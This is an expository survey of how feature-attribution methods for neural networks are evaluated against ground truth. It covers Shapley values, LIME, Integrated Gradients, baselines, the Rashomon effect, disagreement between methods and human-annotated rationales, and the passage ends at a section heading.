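# Ground-truth rationales for evaluating feature attribution in neural networks

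## Attributions, rationales and what ground truth can mean

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine learning model. The model's input consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. An attribution method gives each feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to one output of the model. Different methods often give conflicting scores for the same model and input. Inspecting a trained neural network rarely shows which scores are right, because the network consists of many numerical weights that don't directly show which features mattered. Researchers therefore test attribution methods by constructing cases where they already know the correct answer, called the ground truth, or by proving what conditions an explanation must satisfy.

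A classifier takes an input x with d features and returns a score for each class, often a probability; its prediction is the class with the highest score. To explain that prediction, one fixes the predicted class and studies how its score s(x) changes with the input. In the notation of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), an attribution vector φ contains one number per feature. A rationale R is a subset of the features, without scores, offered as the basis of the prediction. Some models produce rationales directly. Otherwise people derive one from an attribution vector, most commonly by top-k selection, which keeps the k features with the highest attributions.

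*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. The images come from a general hospital and a specialized cancer center, and the center adds a small timestamp to the top-left corner of its images. Far more of the center's patients have cancer, so the network may learn to use the timestamp. The features are pixels, and the attribution vector is a saliency map, which is a heat map the same size as the image. A rationale might be the 200 highest-scored pixels. If those pixels lie on the timestamp, a person inspecting the map will conclude that the network relies on the timestamp, but that conclusion is reliable only if the map is accurate.

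Camburu's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, uses a toy sentiment model whose rules are fully visible. A review scores 0.9 if it contains "very good"; otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice"; otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" therefore scores 0.7. One possible attribution vector gives 0.4 to "nice", 0.3 to "good" and 0 to every other word. If the rationale is the k words with the highest attributions, it is {"nice"} for k = 1 and {"nice", "good"} for k = 2. It is hard to say whether "good" belongs in the rationale, because the model never reaches the rule about "good" once it has found "nice".

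### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that other authors had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did with a particular input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not the model works that way. They worry that a judge who sees an explanation alongside a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend will take it for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

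They rule out human judgment as a test of faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one, and for the same reason nobody can write the correct explanations by hand. Human annotators can write down which features a model ought to use, but that is a poor guide to why it makes mistakes, which need explaining as much as its successes do.

An explanation can help users make better decisions even if it misrepresents the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but every highlight would be false about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will be faithful on all inputs, because explanations are approximations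 that lose information. They therefore ask for measures of how faithful a method is, rather than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

### The label and the model

Measuring faithfulness, even as a matter of degree, requires a ground truth about the model, which is easy to confuse with a ground truth about the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the two. Data ground truth consists of the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. Model ground truth consists of the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. In the X-ray case, the diseased tissue is the data ground truth, but the model ground truth may be the timestamp. If it is, a saliency map that highlights the timestamp matches the model ground truth but not the data ground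 truth.

The two can differ even for a linear model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, predicted death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model, so changing it cannot change the prediction. They computed two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Body mass index received some of the credit in the version that estimates missing features from the known ones, because it correlates with features the model uses, but none in the version that breaks the link between known and missing features.

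Chen and colleagues accept both versions and give a case suited to each. In the first, a bank's rejected applicants want to know what they would have to change. They trained a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order of each ranking. Following the ranking true to the model lowered the predicted risk much faster. In the second, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and the ranking true to the data recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for causes of drug response has little interest in which of several correlated genes a particular regression selected.

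Problems arise when an evaluation uses one standard but draws conclusions about the other. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues generated loan applications from an equation in three variables (job condition, credit score and debt-to-income ratio) and trained networks on them. They then used the equation as the standard for judging LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model around the input. Their loan networks classified all 54 cases correctly. This shows that the networks and the equation agree on the labels of those 54 points, but LIME also queries the network at altered points nearby, where the two may differ. On another of their data sets the network was only 82 percent accurate, although they restricted the test to cases it had classified correctly. A gap between LIME's attribution and the equation could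 come from either LIME or the network, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

Perfect accuracy on a far larger test set would not remove this doubt, because equally accurate models can use different features. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four people give very different accounts of the same events. He supposes a linear regression that uses five of 30 variables, which allows about 140,000 subsets, and sketches three equations with errors within 1 percent of one another. Each equation shows which features it uses, and because the three have no variable in common, no single list drawn from the data could be right for all of them. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three variables, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal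 test error.

The Rashomon set contains every model f whose loss L(f) is at most L* + ε, where L* is the lowest loss any model of that type achieves and ε is a chosen tolerance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five data sets, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, which units were randomly switched off during training, or all of these at once. They then computed the fraction of top-k features shared by pairs of near-best networks that predicted the same class for the same input. The networks could differ markedly in their top features, especially on tabular data when the starting weights varied.

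Feature rankings differ even more between families of models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models with identical predictions across 24 data sets. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5, and the disagreement was mostly between families, such as decision trees and linear models. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined the ten best models for each of 81 data sets and found one feature that ranked first of 20 for one model and eleventh for another of nearly identical accuracy.

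Unlike Breiman's regressions, these three studies call for caution because they measure the effect with attribution methods, which are themselves under test. Two networks may receive different attribution vectors because they use different features or because the method is erratic. Apicella and colleagues accept that low overlap does not prove that the mechanisms differ.

In natural images, an object's outline can be the wrong ground truth for an attribution, because the network may also rely on the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears only in front of trees. A network may classify the species partly by the trees, and an evaluation that used the bird's outline as ground truth would then count a correct attribution to the trees as an error.

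### A known function with several ground truths

Now suppose the model's function is fully known. It takes three features, each 0 or 1. The score s is x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 if at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The function ignores x₃. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), with score 1. To represent a feature as absent, we replace its value with a reference value called the baseline, which is 0 here.

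The simplest approach is to remove one feature at a time and record the drop in the score. Removing x₁ gives the input (0, 1, 1), which still scores 1. The score also stays at 1 when only x₂ or only x₃ is removed, so all three drops are 0. Taken as importance scores, these zeros would mean that no feature mattered, although removing both x₁ and x₂ lowers the score to 0. Zhou and colleagues point out that evaluations that delete features in order of importance have the same flaw, because whichever of the two active inputs is deleted first looks useless.

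A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features can be added. Three features can be added in six orders. Adding x₁ raises the score from 0 to 1 in the three orders where it comes before x₂, and changes nothing in the other three because x₂ has already raised the score to 1. The average for x₁ is 3/6, or 1/2. By symmetry x₂ also gets 1/2, and x₃ gets 0 because adding it never changes the score.

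A third approach looks for a minimal sufficient set, which is a group of features that keeps the prediction the same when all other features are at the baseline, but no longer does so if any member is removed. The set {x₁} qualifies because s(1, 0, 0) = 1, and {x₂} also qualifies. The pair {x₁, x₂} is sufficient but not minimal.

| Approach | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when this feature alone is absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
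| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One minimal sufficient set | in | out | out |
| The other minimal sufficient set | out | in | out |

The arithmetic in the table is correct. One could defend {x₁}, {x₂} or the scores (1/2, 1/2, 0) as the ground truth, or {x₁, x₂}, because the function depends on both. Only the status of x₃ is beyond dispute, because s returns the same value whatever x₃ is.

Camburu's thesis names the two main positions. A neighbourhood explanation, such as Shapley values, describes how the model behaves on average over altered versions of the input. A pointwise explanation identifies the features that the model used on the unaltered input, and a minimal sufficient set is meant to provide this. The two explanations differ for the sentiment model on the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which has a score of 0.9. The minimal sufficient set is {"very",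 "good"}, but the Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very", so selecting the top two features returns {"good", "nice"}.

An evaluator who took the pointwise answer as ground truth would judge correct Shapley values wrong on one word out of two. This would penalize the method for not giving an answer it was not designed to give. Camburu found two published comparisons that invite this confusion. Both tested whether L2X, a method that selects a small sufficient set of features, or Shapley-based methods better recovered the features used by models trained on synthetic data. The two kinds of ground truth happened to agree on those data, so the comparisons were fair, but neither team reported this.

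No one kind of explanation is always better. Camburu describes a model that rates a beer by adding up scores for its aspects. For a review that calls the appearance amazing (1), the smell good (0.6) and the taste bad (−0.6), the total is 1 and the minimal sufficient set is {"amazing", "appearance"}. Smell and taste cancel out, so dropping both leaves the total unchanged, and the explanation omits them even though the model used them.

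Shapley values are also misleading for another of Camburu's models, which rates only the smell and assigns each adjective to the nearest aspect. It returns −0.3 for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" because of "peculiar". Yet the Shapley value of "Tastes" is twice as large in magnitude as that of "peculiar", because the model applies "horrible" to the smell in altered inputs that lack "Tastes". Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar view by considering metrics. They argue that faithfulness is a common requirement that leaves several choices open, so two reasonable definitions can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also argue that the choice has to be justified by how the explanation is used.

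### Measuring agreement with a known answer

Once an experimenter has fixed a ground truth, scoring is simple. Let C be the set of features known to matter and F the set that a rationale selects. Zhou and colleagues use these measures:

- Precision is |F ∩ C| / |F|, the fraction of the selected features that matter.
- Recall is |F ∩ C| / |C|, the fraction of the features that matter which the rationale contains.
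- Attribution share, which they write Attr%, is the sum of |φᵢ| over the features in C, divided by the sum of |φᵢ| over all features. It needs no choice of k.

In an X-ray of 10,000 pixels, a network might be known to use only the timestamp, which covers 200 of them. If the top 400 pixels of a saliency map include 150 from the timestamp, precision is 150/400, or 0.375, and recall is 150/200, or 0.75. A rationale consisting of the whole image would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.02, so recall alone is not enough to judge a map. Precision is also limited by k, the number of pixels selected. When k is 400, precision cannot exceed 0.5, because only 200 pixels matter. For attribution share, the baseline is 2 percent, which is the share that falls on the timestamp when a map spreads its scores evenly over the image.

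A feature can also count against a class, which complicates all of this. *AttributionLab* (2023), a study of attribution methods on networks with known workings, computed precision and recall with and without the negatively contributing pixels in the ground truth. Several methods, including GradCAM, mark only pixels that favor the class, and their recall was higher when the negative pixels were left out. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so its precision and recall were high against all contributing pixels together and low against the positive or the negative ones alone. Attribution share would miss that error because it uses absolute values.

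On the OR function, the score of a rationale depends on which set serves as the ground truth. The rationale {x₁} has precision 1 and recall 1/2 against {x₁, x₂}. Both are 1 against {x₁} and 0 against {x₂}. Shapley values assign all of the attribution to {x₁, x₂} and half of it to {x₁}. For one-at-a-time removal, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding x₃ to a rationale never helps and lowers any precision above zero, whichever of these sets is the ground truth. Zhou and colleagues make it a minimum requirement that attribution methods not highlight features the model completely ignores. LIME and Shapley-based methods define attribution differently, but an explanation that highlights such features is bad under either definition.

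## How attribution methods select features

Most attribution methods follow the same few steps. First, the user or a software default defines what counts as an absent feature. The method then runs the model on altered inputs or computes the model's derivatives, and combines the results into one score per feature. The top k features by score can then serve as the rationale. A different choice at any step can change the rationale, and the methods' formulas usually show which choice caused the change.

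### Six formulas

As before, s(x) is the predicted class's score and d is the number of features. The baseline b has one value for each feature.

| Method | Score φᵢ for feature i | Meaning of absence | Model computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂s/∂xᵢ | none | derivatives at x |
| Input times gradient | xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ | the value 0, implicitly | derivatives at x |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the average of ∂s/∂xᵢ between b and x | the baseline value | derivatives at many points between b and x |
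| Occlusion | s(x) − s(x with bᵢ in place of xᵢ) | the baseline value | scores with one feature absent |
| LIME | coefficient wᵢ of a fitted linear model | the baseline value or a random replacement | scores with random subsets absent |
| Shapley values | weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over subsets S | depends on the value function v | scores for all subsets, or a sample |

The gradient measures how quickly the score changes when a feature moves slightly from its present value, so it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the one-feature model s(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The gradient there is about 0.034, although the score rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

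φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients returns the full 0.993. Software approximates the integral by a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps. Input times gradient is the crudest such approximation, because it uses a baseline of 0 and a single step at x.

LIME works with masks. A mask z has a 1 for each feature that keeps its value and a 0 for each absent feature. LIME runs the model on many masked copies of the input, written x(z), and finds the weights w that minimize

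Σ π(z) · [s(x(z)) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ]² + Ω(w)

The kernel π(z) weights each mask, usually giving more weight to masked copies that resemble the original. The term Ω(w) penalizes complicated linear models. A common penalty pushes small weights to exactly 0, so LIME discards some features before top-k selection.

For Shapley values, the value function v(S) gives the model's score when only the features in S are present. The formula is

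φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out feature i. The fraction is the probability that a random order puts exactly the members of S before i, so this is the same average over orders as before. An exact calculation needs 2^d scores, which is more than a million for 20 features, so most software samples subsets instead. KernelSHAP, a widely used version, fits a linear model to masked inputs as LIME does, but with a kernel for which the complete fit would return the Shapley values.

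Top-k selection also requires choosing whether to rank features by signed value or by magnitude, because scores can be negative. If three features score 5, 1 and −4, the top two are the first and second by signed value, but the first and third by magnitude. A user who wants evidence for the predicted class needs the signed ranking, because ranking by magnitude also selects evidence against that class.

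### How the baseline decides the selection

The model s(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ has a score of 7 at the input (1, 2). Its gradient is (3, 2) at every input, so a one-feature rationale based on the gradient contains x₁.

With the baseline (0, 0), occlusion selects x₂, because setting x₂ to 0 lowers the score by 4, from 7 to 3, while setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by 3, from 7 to 4. Integrated Gradients also assigns 3 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, because it multiplies the constant derivatives, 3 and 2, by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 2. Shapley values are the same, because x₁ adds 3 to the score and x₂ adds 4, whichever is added first.

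With the baseline (0, 1), x₂ changes only from 1 to 2, so its contribution falls to 2. All three methods now return (3, 2) and select x₁. Only the baseline has changed, so it accounts for the different selection.

The appropriate baseline depends on what the features represent. Suppose the model predicts the risk of a loan, x₁ is the number of missed payments and x₂ is the number of adults in the household. No household has zero adults, so (0, 1) is a more sensible baseline than (0, 0). Relative to this baseline, which represents a single adult with no missed payments, the applicant's missed payment raised the predicted risk more than the second adult did. If x₂ were instead the number of other outstanding loans, (0, 0) would be the natural choice and x₂ would rank first.

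When a function multiplies two features, changing the baseline can reduce one feature's attribution to 0. For s(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). With the second baseline, x₁ already has its baseline value, so it gets no credit. The same happens in images when the baseline is black, coded as 0. Input times gradient then gives every black pixel a score of 0, however much the network relies on dark regions.

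### Averaging over absent features

A single baseline is the simplest value function. It takes the features in S from x and the rest from b. Other value functions fill the absent features with random draws and average the scores that result. The marginal value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones, while the conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known features:

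- marginal: v(S) = E[s(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[s(X) given that X_S = x_S]

Chen and colleagues' two versions of Shapley values correspond to these, and only the conditional one gave credit to the unused body mass index.

The choice between the marginal and conditional value functions can also change a selection when the model uses every feature. Suppose the model is 3x₁ + 2x₂, and in its data x₂ is always twice x₁ and both average 0. At (1, 2), the marginal value function gives contributions of 3 and 4, as the baseline (0, 0) did. Under the conditional value function, x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 2 and vice versa, so either feature alone brings the expected score to 7. Whichever feature comes first in an order receives 7 and the other receives 0. The Shapley values are therefore 3.5 each, and a one-feature rationale depends on how the software breaks ties.

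Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, list many more ways to represent a feature's absence, including blurring part of an image, filling it in with a generative model, and training the network to accept missing values. They point out that some of these do not remove the feature completely, since a large object such as a mountain remains recognizable after blurring.

One argument for the conditional value function is a proof that, for a given data distribution, no other choice gives predictions from partial inputs that obey the laws of probability. The proof concerns what one should predict from partial information, not which inputs the model uses, so it does not settle the case of body mass index. The conditional distributions are also hard to estimate for every subset of inputs, so most software relies on an approximation.

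### What the unifying analyses cover

Covert and colleagues classify 26 methods by how they remove features, which model behavior they measure, and how they summarize the effects. The framework includes occlusion, LIME, Shapley methods, and methods that return a subset of features without scores. It excludes gradient-based methods.

In the examples so far, the behavior being explained is the score for the predicted class. Some methods instead measure the model's error on the true label, which can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. A feature that pushes the model towards a wrong answer contributes positively to the predicted class's score and negatively to accuracy.

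The methods' summaries differ only when features interact. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that recognizes study rooms. Its score is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if its object is present and 0 if absent. The book has an independent effect of 3 and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2, so the score is 5 when all three are present.

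Covert and colleagues prove that LIME, without its penalty, reproduces four simpler summaries if one chooses the right kernel. Applied to the study room with a baseline of 0, they give these scores:

| Masks that the kernel counts | Resulting summary | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one feature absent | Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| At most one feature present | Effect of adding each feature alone | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
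| All masks equally | Banzhaf values | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| All masks, with Shapley weights | Shapley values | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

Banzhaf values, like Shapley values, come from game theory, but they average a feature's effect equally over all subsets instead of over all orders. The book ranks first in every summary, so top-1 selection gives the same rationale each time, although the book's score ranges from 3 to 5. The desk and lamp score zero when each object is added alone, because neither has any effect without the others.

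Deng and colleagues derive such splits for networks in general by expanding the network's output around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of terms built from the output's derivatives. Terms with one feature make up the independent effects, and terms with several make up the interactions. They prove that fourteen attribution methods amount to different rules for distributing these effects among the features. One is DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back through the network. Because the series requires a smooth function, the analysis covers networks with the common ReLU activation only through a smooth approximation.

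They then propose three tests of a fair split. A feature should receive all of its independent effect, an interaction should go only to the features involved, and their shares should add up to the whole interaction. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and one version of DeepLIFT pass all three. Occlusion fails because it credits the study room's interaction of 2 to each of three objects, for a total of 6. Giving the entire interaction to the book would also pass, so the tests cannot show that equal shares are the ground truth. Later results on axioms address the limits of such requirements.

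Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, start from a different idea. They treat an explanation as a simple model g, usually linear, that imitates the network f near one input. The best g minimizes the expected loss between f and g over random perturbations of that input. Eight methods fit this description and differ only in the perturbations and the loss:

| Methods | Perturbation of the input | Loss |
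|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | add Gaussian noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | add Gaussian noise | difference in gradients |
| Gradient | add Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | difference in gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | scale the whole input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | difference in gradients |
| Input times gradient | scale the whole input by a factor approaching 1 | difference in gradients |
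| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | set features to 0 with random masks, drawn differently for each method | squared error |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME is a variant of LIME that uses the same noise. DeepLIFT and GradCAM, which Deng and colleagues cover, do not fit.

Han and colleagues use this framework to prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any network, even the best single linear model must make an error of a certain size somewhere in the input space. An explanation that fits the network closely in one neighborhood has a worst error at least that large in another. Looking for the best explanation without choosing a neighborhood is therefore futile. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that users learn nothing new about a model from common explanations unless they assume that the model is robust or simple.

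The theorem does not apply when the network is linear, because one linear model fits it everywhere. The network 3x₁ + 2x₂ is therefore a useful check on what the theorem explains. The gradient and occlusion select different features for this network, although both approximate it without error. The gradient gives the coefficients 3 and 2, while occlusion multiplies each coefficient by its feature's distance from the baseline.

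Sarpong and Commey survey the widest range of scoring methods, describing each by its value function, baseline, path from the baseline to the input, distribution of perturbations and any rule for passing credit backwards through the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn. In a ReLU network without bias terms, one common version of LRP gives exactly the same scores as input times gradient, so a study that reported both would be duplicating a result.

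### Methods that output a rationale directly

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) relates feature attribution to three classical approaches to feature selection in statistics. Filters score each feature and keep those above a threshold, wrappers run the model repeatedly on different subsets, and embedded methods build the selection into the model. The classical methods select one set of features for all inputs, while an attribution method can select a different set for each input.

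In this scheme, top-k selection from gradients is a filter, and occlusion and LIME are wrappers. Some networks use attention weights to set how much each word contributes to an internal average. Keeping the top k words by attention weight is usually a filter too, although the weights resemble an embedded selection, because most of these networks give every word some weight and so use them all.

The rationalizer of Lei and colleagues (2016) is a true embedded method. One part of the network selects words as the rationale, and another predicts the label from those words alone, so the other words can affect the prediction only by influencing which words are selected. This is a good reason to expect the rationale to be faithful, but the method can fail when the choice of words itself conveys the prediction.

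Networks that choose whole words are also harder to train, because each choice is a yes-or-no decision. In Treviso and Martins's experiments, Lei and colleagues' design classified 82.0 percent of short film-review sentences correctly, compared with 86.2 percent for a similar network with ordinary attention and 82.5 percent for a simple model that ignored word order. Treviso and Martins's alternative, an attention mechanism that gives many words a weight of exactly 0, reached 86.3 percent.

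Rationalizers explain their own predictions, so they cannot help someone who already has a classifier to explain. L2X trains a separate selector for an existing model. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, F(x_S) is a prediction from the features in S alone, and L2X looks for

the set S of size k that minimizes loss(F(x_S), F(x))

It therefore seeks k features that reproduce the model's full prediction. INVASE, another learned selector, looks for

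the set S that minimizes E[loss(F(x_S), Y)] + λ|S|

where Y is drawn from the labels that occur with inputs like x. The penalty λ charges for each feature, so the size of the rationale can vary between inputs.

L2X targets the model's output, F(x), while INVASE targets the label in the data, Y, so testing both against the same planted features would compare methods that have different goals.

Selecting a set also differs from selecting the top k scores. For the earlier function x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1, 1), top-2 selection from Shapley values returns {x₁, x₂}. With k = 2, {x₁, x₃} satisfies the L2X objective equally well, because x₁ already fixes the output and any feature can fill the second place. The function does not depend on x₃, so this rationale fails Zhou and colleagues' minimum requirement even though it fully satisfies the L2X objective. The INVASE penalty removes x₃ but also removes either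 x₁ or x₂. Covert and colleagues warn that a selector may likewise keep only one of a group of correlated features.

Once trained, a selector produces a rationale in a single pass, whereas a wrapper must run the model many times for each input. The selector's search over subsets happens during training, so training errors carry over into its explanations.

### How far selections overlap in practice

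*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They typically looked at the top five to ten features, and all but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

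Krishna and colleagues measured how much attribution methods overlap in the features they select. Feature agreement is the number of features that two top-k sets share, divided by k. Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same position in both rankings, and sign agreement counts only shared features that have the same sign. They also computed the Spearman rank correlation, which compares two complete rankings and runs from −1 to 1. They applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) to models of tabular data, news text and images.

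The tabular data set COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained to predict whether a defendant had a high risk score, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but with k = 5 it is a weak test because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and two random sets have an average agreement of 0.71.

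On tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The example 3x₁ + 2x₂ predicts this split, because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second multiplies sensitivity by the distance from a baseline.

On news text, with k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Eleven words were about a quarter of an average text, so two random selections would have a feature agreement of roughly 0.25. The gradient and input times gradient had a feature agreement of 0.61, far above chance, but about four of their 11 words still differed.

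LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches of each image, had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two pairs differ in both method and feature size, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from each.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that attribution methods disagree more as models become more complex, and they found similar or greater disagreement for neural networks compared with logistic regression. Complexity cannot be the only cause, because methods disagree even on a sum of two terms. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

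Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of this disagreement comes from baselines. They sort methods for neural networks into four groups by what they compute:

- sensitivity to small changes, as with the gradient and SmoothGrad
- contributions relative to a fixed, implicit reference, usually zero, as with input times gradient and LRP
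- contributions relative to a baseline that the user chooses, as with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT
- contributions relative to the average prediction, as with DeepSHAP and other approximations of Shapley values

To compare the groups, they simulated data in which each of 12 features adds its own known effect to the outcome, and trained 200 networks for each setting. For each feature, they correlated its attributions over 1,000 test inputs with its true effects. Changing the baseline does not affect this correlation if it shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same amount.

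By this measure, much of the disagreement disappeared. With numerical features centered on zero and standard encodings for categories, most methods in the last three groups gave similar results that tracked the true effects. Input times gradient did worse on nonlinear effects, and a version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions differently was unreliable. The sensitivity methods did not track the effects at all. For a linear effect, the gradient is the same at every input, even though the feature's contribution changes with its value.

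The methods disagreed again when Koenen and Wright ranked features within each input, as top-k selection does. In a simulation where ten of 20 features mattered, they checked whether each method ranked those ten highest. The gradient, which had failed the previous test, was almost perfect for linear effects. DeepSHAP was the most reliable overall, and methods with a single baseline were noticeably weaker. These methods give a score near 0 to any feature whose value is close to its baseline value, even if the model relies heavily on that feature. For example, with the baseline (0, 2), x₂ would get no credit in 3x₁ + 2x₂ when x₂ = 2.

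Krishna and colleagues compared features within one prediction, while Koenen and Wright computed correlations for one feature across many predictions. The studies therefore measured different things, although Koenen and Wright see their first result as contradicting the disagreement problem. A person reading a rationale compares features within one prediction, where baselines still matter. Koenen and Wright's simulations also had no correlated features or interactions, the conditions under which conditional value functions differ from marginal ones and Shapley values differ from occlusion. They took the true effects from the equation that generated the data, so some of the errors may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods.

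Occlusion and Shapley values with the same value function must agree if each feature's contribution is independent of the others, so a difference between their exact scores shows that features interact, as it did for the study room. Sarpong and Commey are therefore slightly too strict when they conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of perturbations.

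Methods that share a value function use the same definition of absence, so if that definition is unsuitable, they will be wrong together. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation that an explanation is right. For 3x₁ + 2x₂, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all select x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and x₁ with the baseline (0, 1). Training can also produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between explanation methods part of a network's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree.

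## Rationales marked by human annotators

Attribution methods can agree with one another and all be wrong, so testing them requires an independent standard. Human annotators can provide one by marking the parts of an input that justify its label, such as the words that make a film review positive or the region of an X-ray that shows a tumor. Evaluators then treat these marks as the correct rationale and measure how well a method's highest-scored features match them.

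*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that combines seven text datasets in which human annotators marked rationales. Later studies still use its measures.

| Data set | What the model decides | Average tokens | Annotator agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | not measured |
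| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer about a passage is true | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

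Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance. If two annotators agree on a fraction p of the tokens, and would agree on a fraction q by marking at random at their usual rates, then κ = (p − q)/(1 − q). Two people who each mark a random tenth of a text agree on 82 percent of its tokens, so 91 percent agreement gives a κ of only 0.5. ERASER's κ values are high, but those for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI are inflated because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. Evidence Inference has no κ because only one medical professional marked each article, which took 31 minutes on average.

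The instructions also affect what annotators mark. In e-SNLI, when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could mark words only in the second, although that judgment depends on both sentences. In Movie Reviews, the original annotators marked only enough text to justify the label, about 7 percent of a review. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the supporting evidence in a sample of 50 reviews, the marks covered 19 percent. A rationale containing exactly this evidence would have a precision of only about 0.4 against marks like the original ones.

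Some researchers now save labor by having a language model draft the rationales. For *LIME-LLM* (2026), two people independently verified such drafts. Their agreement, on a measure similar to κ, was 0.84 for sentiment and 0.64 for grammaticality, though they may have agreed partly because they started from the same drafts.

### Scoring an attribution against the marks

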